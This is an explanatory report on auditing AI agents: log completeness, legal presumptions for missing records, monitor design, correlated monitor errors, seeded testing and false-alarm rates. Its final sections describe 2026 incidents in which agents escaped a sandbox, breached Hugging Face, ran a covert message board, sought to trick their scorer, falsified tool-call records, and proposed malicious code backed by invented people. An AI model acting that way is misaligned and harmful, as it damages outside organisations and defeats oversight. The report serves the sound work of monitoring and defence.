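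Suppose the shop claims that every one of its 200 large refunds had a valid approval. One refund without a valid approval contradicts the claim, so a checker can save time by looking for exceptions first, especially among refunds that appear in the payment company's ledger but not in the agent's log. If the checker finds valid approvals for 199 refunds but can't find the records for the last, the claim is undecidable. Even 200 valid approvals wouldn't support the claim without evidence that the shop issued only 200 large refunds.

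A single mistyped order number can contradict a claim about "every" action. The shop could instead claim that at least 99% of large refunds had a valid approval, which allows two exceptions in 200. It would have to choose that percentage before it knew the result.

### A field that nobody recorded

A log can list every action and still not show whether a particular rule was followed. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule needs a certain field, and that field is missing from every entry that could help decide the rule, the rule is undecidable, however many entries the log has. They don't consider this a deep result, since they define a rule as decidable only when the record has all the fields it needs. But it means one omission in a log's design can affect a whole class of policies.

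One of their example policies forbids an agent from contacting an outside network after reading a certain class of data, unless something has sanitized the data first. Suppose the log has the time of every database read and network call, but not the class of data read. A checker couldn't tell which reads the policy applied to. For the same reason, it couldn't decide whether any other policy about that class was met, such as one limiting who may read it.

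The shop's missing field might be the approved amount. If the authorization server stored only the order number, approvals of $620 and $260 for order 81 would produce identical entries. The shop couldn't check whether refunds matched their approvals, whether an added postage charge was within a tolerance, or whether a manager had approved more than a daily maximum. If four of its ten rules used the approved amount, the shop could check at most six. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the percentage of policies that a firm can decide from its records.

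Their definition is slightly stricter than necessary. If a complete log has no approval of any kind for order 81, the refund broke the rule regardless of the missing amount. The checker needs the amount only when an approval exists.

If a field was never recorded and left no trace elsewhere, later analysis can't recover it. Before launch, the shop should list the fields each criterion needs and look for them in a sample entry from each log. Its refund criterion needs the order, the amount, the times of the approval and the refund, and the approver's identity.

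### Should silence count as a violation?

A customer might object that the firm chose its logging system, so the firm should lose if the log has no relevant entry. Zhao raises this as a discussion question but doesn't answer it. Courts have to answer it, and European and American rules differ.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Once an injured person has shown that their claim is plausible, they can get a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective, but the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. The duty applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it works better against a firm that withholds a log than against one that never kept one.

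In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) applies when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic records that it should have preserved and that can't be replaced from another source. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, explains that a court may presume the lost records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. If the party merely failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and the loss harmed the other side, the court can order only the measures needed to cure that harm.

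In a note quoted in Utah Courts' *URCP Jan 25 Agenda* (2017), the committee behind the rule reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably expect it to hurt them, but records lost through carelessness could have favoured either side. The same reasoning applies to tx-31, since a storage migration would have deleted a valid grant as easily as it would have hidden the absence of one.

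A presumption can fairly decide who bears the loss when the facts are unclear, but it doesn't establish what the agent did. A shop that recorded every gap in its log as an unapproved refund might retrain its agent when the fault was in its log storage. The shop can instead keep the verdict "undecidable" and attach a consequence to it, such as stopping the agent from issuing large refunds until the log works again. It should choose the consequence in advance, along with the decision rule.

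| Treatment of a missing record | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| It counts as a violation | The firm, including when the action complied |
| It counts as compliance | Anyone harmed by an action that didn't comply |
| It is undecidable, with no consequence | Mostly the person who needs an answer, such as a customer with a complaint |
| It is undecidable, with a consequence set in advance | The firm, up to the limit of that consequence |

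### Approving every action singly

Another objection is that P-7 is too lenient because it allows batch approvals instead of requiring a person to look at each action separately. Zhao replies that constant requests may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. He offers no measurements, but the shop required approval only for refunds above $500 because of a similar concern.

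The proof requires an independent record of the details that a person approved, but one grant can cover many actions if it lists the details of each. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty coffee machine, and eight customers each need a $600 refund. A manager could approve one grant listing the eight orders and amounts. The checker could test each refund against the list, and a ninth refund or a changed amount would fail. A grant worded only as "refunds for the recall" would be much weaker, because nobody could tell which orders the manager had agreed to.

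Batches can also lose the shop money, because a manager may skim a list of 50 refunds and miss one that looks wrong. With individual approvals, the shop pays for the manager's time and customers wait longer, and the shop may also lose money to mistakes if the manager stops reading. For a rare and irreversible action, such as a very large payment, a separate approval is probably worth the delay. Neither method can prove that the person understood what they approved.

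### Do undecidable verdicts reward poor records?

The three verdicts might also seem to let careless firms avoid an unfavorable verdict, because a firm with poor logs gets "undecidable" while one with good logs risks "contradicted".

Financial auditors do not give a clean opinion when evidence is missing. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, sets out the procedure. If the possible effects of the missing evidence are material but limited, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor gives no opinion, which the standard calls a disclaimer. Either way, the auditor has to explain why the evidence was unavailable. If it was unavailable because the company's managers restricted the audit, the auditor asks them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor reports this to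 the people who oversee them and looks for other evidence. If that search fails and the effects could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit where possible.

An undecidable verdict can also work if the checker reports it separately. *Operational Identity* (2026) uses the verdicts pass, fail and indeterminate for a different kind of audit. It warns that combining pass and indeterminate would make a system that nobody could examine look compliant. For the shop's 200 refunds, an accurate report would be "188 complied, none broke the rule and 12 are undecidable", because "no violations found" would leave out the 12 undecidable cases.

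The report should also list the policy version, period and records next to the verdict, to show what the verdict covers. *Record Sufficiency* notes that readers tend to take status words too broadly, for instance by reading "accepted" as "true". Someone could likewise read "supported" as "the agent is safe". A form with required fields helps only a little. In the paper's tests, an automatic check of the form accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank.

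Part of the objection still stands. A firm that knows one refund had no approval would gain by losing the log if it is penalized less for an undecidable verdict than for a contradicted one. A harsher penalty for deliberate destruction, as in Rule 37(e), reduces that incentive, but someone has to prove intent. Penalizing every gap in the log as heavily as a violation removes the incentive without requiring proof of intent, but it punishes a small firm for an honest storage failure.

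Penalties for gaps can also encourage people to fill them with false entries. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation described it as positive, but some reported that colleagues had adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. A shop that penalises its refund team for missing approvals should therefore take the approvals from the authorization server, where the team can't add them later.

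## Choosing and testing the monitor

A monitor can return the wrong verdict even when the records are good. The shop could have a program compare refunds with approvals, ask a second AI model to look for anything suspicious, or have an employee review the refunds. Each method makes different mistakes, and the shop can measure many of them before it relies on the monitor.

### Rules, models and people

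| Monitor | What it can judge | Speed and cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Conditions on recorded fields, such as an amount or the age of an approval | Milliseconds per check, after hours of writing and checking the rules | Misses whatever the rules leave out, and applies them literally |
| AI model | Meaning, such as whether a request covers an action | Usually seconds, plus a fee for each check | Gives inconsistent answers, and can be swayed by the text it reads |
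| Person | Context missing from the records, and whether the policy makes sense in this case | Minutes, plus wages | Stops paying attention after many similar requests |

People often miss dangerous actions when they have to approve a long series of routine ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers approving or rejecting its coding agent's commands. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, a monitor based on an AI model, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

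Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rates, even though a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the decline during a session supports the shop's choice to send only large refunds to a manager. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests, so people may consider a few larger decisions more carefully.

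Auto mode combines fixed rules with a model, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project. For most other actions, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If that decision is to block, the model reviews the action again, reasoning before it decides.

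The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving an action. It also removes tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the full process reduced this to 0.4%. But the full process also missed more of the dangerous actions than the quick check alone, including 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

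In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The shop's refund criterion doesn't require this judgement, because a program can check whether the authorization server holds an approval for the same order and amount.

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Across 128 scenarios that varied in how specific the request was and how much damage an action could do, it missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The article's figures imply that the fixed rules let 51 of the missed actions through without sending them to the model. A Claude model labelled the actions as risky or harmless, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors too. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81% shows that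 a miss rate means little without a description of the test cases.

### Why two monitors can miss the same fault

A second monitor is useful only if it catches violations that the first one misses. If both use the agent's own model, an instruction hidden in a customer's email could mislead the agent and any monitor that reads the same email.

A model may also be lenient when monitoring its own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they attribute it to themselves. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated. A test that uses only actions written by other models or people can therefore overstate how well a model monitors itself.

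Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how often two checks miss the same fault:

```
P(both miss) = pA × pB + r × √( pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB) )
```

Here pA and pB are the shares of violations that each monitor misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each monitor misses 10%. If their misses are independent, r is 0 and 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of violations get past both. If r is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, so 5.5% get past both. The second monitor still nearly halves the misses, but more than five times as many violations get through as when the misses are independent.

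A weak second monitor adds little, even if its errors are barely correlated with the first monitor's. In Anthropic's study, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the testers and auto mode, close to the 100 expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation was about 0.09. But adding the testers' review would have caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

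For a larger panel, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of monitors, which is the number of independent ones whose average vote would carry as much information:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Nine monitors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent monitors. At that correlation, no number of monitors is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

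Researchers have measured these correlations for AI models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how two sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
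|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. These tasks differ from checking an agent's actions, so the figures are only a rough guide to r for a monitor.

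Using models from different companies may not help much. On the same response pairs, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

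Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of only 0.07), but the small models were also less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. The effective number measures independent information, so it doesn't predict which panel will be more accurate.

A firm that uses a panel of reviewers needs to test the whole panel together, because the average correlation between reviewers doesn't determine how often they all miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two mathematical models in which each of nine reviewers misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two is about 0.44. In one, no reviewer can catch certain faults, and all nine miss the same 4.6% of faults. In the other, faults vary gradually in difficulty, and all nine miss the same 0.9%.

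Replacing one kind of AI judge with another may not solve the problem either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models made nearly all the same confident errors as a cheaper, faster kind of judge, so combining the two helped only slightly.

A fixed rule doesn't share a model with the agent, but the same fault can still affect both, such as an incomplete log. If one employee misreads the policy and writes both the agent's instructions and the rule, the agent can break the policy and still pass the check. A second person should therefore compare the rule with the policy.

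### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander's September 2026 protocol grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. They use "substrate" to mean the technical components a system depends on, including its model, tools and safeguards.

| Axis | Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review their own work | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
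| Substrate | What do the auditor and the agent share? | The same model family, tools and safeguards | No AI model in common, and a separate route to the data |
| Evidence | Who could have altered the records unnoticed? | The agent itself, because the record is its own account | Nobody, unless they break the attested hardware that produced the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appointed an auditor who used the agent's own model and relied on the agent's own account, the audit would score 0.

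The paper's best-known figure is for an ordinary internal audit, in which a company's audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to check the first agent's work against logs that the company could alter. In the paper's model, this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only the two types that the logs can show. It finds none of the other two types, which are log entries rewritten afterwards and secret coordination between the agents.

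That 5.9% is a calculation from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, rather than a measurement. They assumed that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause common to both agents, so the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assumed that the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible values for the share of misses with a common cause and for the reporting rate give results between 2.0% and 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find for themselves.

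The comparisons between audits are more useful, although they also depend on assumed values. An external firm that used the agent's model family would find 8.9% of the type of fault it was worst at detecting. An internal team with different technology and attested records would find 51.6%. For the shop, changing the monitor could therefore matter more than hiring an outside firm that uses the same model family. A customer who distrusts the whole shop would still want the outside firm.

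The overall grade can also mislead. The internal team in that comparison gets a 1 because it works for the company, while an audit with a 2 on every axis would find only 45.8% of its hardest type of fault. The protocol therefore requires auditors to publish all three grades.

Public descriptions of agents rarely make clear whether an agent's checker is independent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers, manuals and other documents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but only four clearly showed whether the checker was independent. Some developers may have independent checks that they don't describe.

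### A test with known answers

The shop can test its monitor on cases where it already knows the right verdict. Before the test, it fixes the policy version and decision rule, as it would for a claim about the agent, and decides what counts as a catch and what error rates it will accept.

Testers then copy complete records and insert into the copies each kind of violation the criterion is meant to catch. They delete fields and whole records from some copies to see whether the monitor marks those cases as undecided. They also include cases without violations, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every violation.

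| Test case | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| A $740 refund with no approval in a complete log | Broke the rule |
| A $740 refund with an approval for $470 | Broke the rule |
| A $740 refund with a matching approval that is 25 hours old | Broke the rule |
| A $740 refund with a matching approval that is 23 hours old | Complied |
| A $500 refund with no approval | The criterion doesn't apply |
| A $740 refund whose approval has lost its amount | Undecidable |
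| A $740 refund with no approval found, and a day of the approval log missing | Undecidable |

Cases close to a limit are particularly useful. A program that used "at least $500" instead of "above $500" would pass every other test in the table but wrongly flag the $500 refund.

The shop should report the results for each kind of violation, since an average could hide the fact that a monitor catches every missing approval but no outdated ones. If it uses two monitors, it should run both on the same cases and record which ones each misses. It can then make its own estimate of how correlated their misses are. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. For a monitor built on the agent's model, the agent itself should produce some of the test violations, in a copy of the shop's systems.

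Part of the test set should stay hidden from whoever improves the monitor. Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that auto mode had missed, and Anthropic used them to improve it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

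The 17% miss rate is less certain, because Anthropic measured it on the same 52 cases it had used to tune the quick check and compare designs. The set is also so small that, even if it were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### Rare violations and false alarms

A monitor with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions in a month, of which 10 break a rule. The monitor detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions. On average, it would flag about 10 violations and 500 harmless actions, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

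| | Violations | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | About 500 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | About 99,490 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |

Only about one alert in 54 is real. An employee who takes five minutes to review each alert would spend more than 42 hours a month to find nine or ten violations. After dozens of false alerts in a row, the employee may dismiss a real one.

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch one more violation every two months. Reducing false alarms from 0.5% to 0.05% would remove about 450 alerts a month, and about one in six of the remaining alerts would be real. For a monitor like this, the false-alarm rate affects the workload much more than the detection rate does.

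A second check can reduce false alarms too. If it dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, about 25 false alerts and eight or nine real ones would remain. But if the second check shares the first monitor's mistakes, it will keep many of the false alerts.

The disruption a false alarm causes also depends on what happens next. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach without involving anyone, and it turns to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A monitor that sends every alert to an employee needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

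The shop's refund rule mostly avoids this problem because it applies to only 40 refunds a month. A general monitor that checked every tool call for "suspicious behaviour" would be closer to the example with 100,000 actions.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the shop checks 300 randomly chosen small refunds and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all small refunds were wrong, the chance of finding no wrong ones in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If more than 1% were wrong, there would be a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one.

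If n checks find no failures, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/n. The shop issues 1,960 small refunds a month, so a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 20 wrong refunds a month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the shop would have to find no failures in 3,000 checks.

The 3/n rule also applies to false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company's test of its own tool, which raised no false alarms in 60 clean cases. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%, or about 5,000 false alerts in 100,000 actions.

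The bound fails if the checks aren't a random sample. An employee who picks refunds with complete paperwork may avoid the ones that went wrong. The bound also fails if the checker can miss wrong refunds. If the check finds only 60% of them, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of about 1.7% rather than 1%. And the bound is weak evidence about next month's refunds if the shop changes the agent's model before then.

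Repeated tests can make a sample look larger than it is. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario may all fail for the same reason. If each scenario counts once, the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

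The result is also weak evidence of how much auto mode contributed. With the safeguard off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time without a monitor.

If the shop checks all 200 of its large refunds, it needs the 3/n rule only if it treats them as evidence about future refunds. It can describe those 200 without the rule because it hasn't taken a sample.

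### The verifier tax

A monitor can stop a violation without helping the agent finish the job properly, which Dantas and colleagues call the "verifier tax". Their evidence is the study mentioned earlier, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions but agents rarely finished more than 5% of tasks safely and correctly. The original study reports the monitor's effect differently.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations with two small open-weight models. The agent acted alone in some conversations. In the rest, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action, using either general instructions alone or those instructions plus the firm's policy. The table compares the agent alone with the version whose monitor had the policy.

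| Model and tasks | All completed tasks | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Almost no tasks ended safely and correctly even without a monitor, so the monitor didn't cause the low figures. It may have helped GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, although the results varied a lot between runs. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, as agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with planning and checking.

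The 94% figure is the share of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals on retail tasks that the monitor rejected. It is hard to reconcile with a separate audit of the same conversations, which found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of them. By that count, at least 280 conversations with the policy monitor contained a violation. If those violations were the 6% that the monitor missed, it must have rejected more than 4,000 proposals, but the whole study recorded only about 2,500 rejections. The two figures probably measure different things.

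In one of these cases, from a run without a monitor, a customer didn't want to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. The benchmark counted the task as a success. Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed rule that rejects any identifier the agent didn't obtain earlier in the session, but they didn't test it.

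The shop should also test what happens after the monitor blocks an action. In the study, if the monitor rejected three proposals in a row, the software carried out the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 conversations, but a shop that used the same design could pay a refund that its own monitor had rejected. The shop's gateway should instead hold the refund until a person decides.

Results from two small models acting as their own monitors don't show that all monitoring has this effect. With Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed rules, Soteria nearly doubled the share of retail tasks completed without a violation. To find out which result is closer to its own case, the shop should run the same requests with the monitor on and off and compare the share that the agent completes correctly and without a violation, since a count of blocked actions doesn't show whether the monitor raises or lowers that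 share.

### When to revise a criterion

A test result applies to the agent, monitor and tools used in the test. When the agent's model changes, the agent may make different mistakes or leave different gaps in its log, as happened with SWE-agent. The shop should rerun the seeded test whenever it changes the agent's model or the monitor's. Comparing results case by case will show whether a new version that catches more overall misses something the old one caught.

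A new tool may create actions that no criterion covers, or let the agent avoid an existing check. If the shop lets its agent run Python programs, the agent may be able to issue refunds without its usual refund tool. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in auto mode by suspending users' rules that allow any Python command, because commands allowed by those rules would never reach the monitor.

A change in the number of alerts is another reason to recheck the monitor. If the monitor with 100,000 monthly actions normally produces about 510 alerts, the total would usually vary by chance between about 465 and 555, provided the alerts are independent. A rise could come from a new kind of request or a fault in the agent. A fall could mean that the agent has improved or that a log has stopped arriving. The shop can more easily tell which if it regularly sends a known violation through a test account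 and checks that an alert appears.

The shop shouldn't relax a limit only because it produces too many alerts. It first needs to check a sample of them, since some may be real violations that nobody had noticed. If it changes the limit, it should record the reason and give the criterion a new version number. Reports on earlier refunds should keep the verdict under the version that applied at the time, even if the shop also checks those refunds against the new one.

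## How unauthorised agent actions were discovered in 2026

A test with planted violations shows whether a monitor can catch them, but not how long a real violation would go unnoticed. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea. In each, an AI agent acted without authorisation, and discovery took from a few days to several months.

| Incident | Date of the action | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
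| Anthropic's models and three outside organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest action to disclosure |
| Google's Gemini, in a contractor's test | May | Confirmation came in September | Three to five months to confirmation |
| An OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | Six to eleven weeks |
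| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed by 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | About two days, then another week |
| Agents in a UK government test | 25 to 28 July | The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July | Up to three days |
| An OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI had disclosed it by 25 September | Up to five days to disclosure |

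A company may know about an incident well before disclosing it, so the delays for Anthropic, Google and the September training run are upper limits. The table omits undiscovered incidents, which probably makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Five of the six incidents arose in tests or training, where developers often switch off safeguards or set very hard tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often agents take unauthorised actions in ordinary work.

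### Two companies with half the evidence each

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. In July, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the agents got out, and from 11 to 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains how the company noticed an intrusion. The company uses a language model to sort through its security records, and several related signals suggested that someone had broken in. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to produce a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruder had used or taken. The company cut off the intruder's access on 13 July.

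From these records, Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not who was responsible or which model was behind it. It reported the case to law enforcement. In a later timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The count therefore depends partly on records from the agent's side and could miss actions missing from those logs.

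OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, this activity wasn't part of the Hugging Face intrusion. But while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service.

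On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials that OpenAI's agents had. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own breach, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Linking the intrusion to OpenAI's agents required both companies' records, because Hugging Face's showed which credentials an intruder had taken and OpenAI's showed that its agents had them. The companies made the link nine days after the intrusion began, thanks to an alert about something else.

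The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI later changed its description of the second model. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company calls it a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The August report calls it a research prototype, similar in scale to Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a reader of the first would probably have expected the model to become a product.

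### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an unauthorised message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

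On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity crashed the store. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline and repaired the weakness they had found. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

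In this case, the monitoring tools raised alerts two weeks and six days before the intrusion, but the response was weaker than the monitoring. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't know about the message board or its significance in early July, although responders had linked it to the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. A firm that tests its monitor with planted violations should therefore also check how its staff respond to the alerts.

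OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it made the claim, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

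### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which the institute ran seven models 122 times in two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
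|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go outside its scope to solve the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. For these reasons, 10 in 122 isn't an estimate of how often a deployed agent would do the same.

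In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

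The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some had gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert. AISI had no real-time monitoring of this test and has since said that it will introduce it.

The alert also led to only one run at first. AISI found the rest by scanning the transcripts of all 122 runs and having experts read them. This combination worked well because a record from outside the agent revealed a problem, and investigators then used the agents' own records to find related actions. The count still depends on AISI's own search. News coverage such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* repeats that count rather than providing a second one. AISI plans an independent review by METR.

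### What METR learned from messages and reasoning

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents behaved and reasoned in the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

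METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, which Hugging Face had attributed to a single autonomous system. They divided the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test so they could gather information for the others. An outside service can count the requests it receives, but it may not be able to tell how many agents made them or how those agents cooperated.

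Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many believed their tasks were impossible and thought the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Investigators could hardly have learned of this mistaken belief from Hugging Face's records, since an agent looking for answers might have copied the same files.

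METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts. They labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The two motives often overlapped, and METR didn't check the classifications in detail.

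Agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Records of the agents' actions alone could have shown that no warning arrived, but not that a few agents had considered sending one. Other agents may have considered it without writing it down.

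In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had altered the record of their own tool calls, for example by making a transcript show one command when another had run. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and none successfully rewrote earlier entries, but METR couldn't rule out subtler changes. The agents made these false entries themselves, whereas in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, researchers inserted them.

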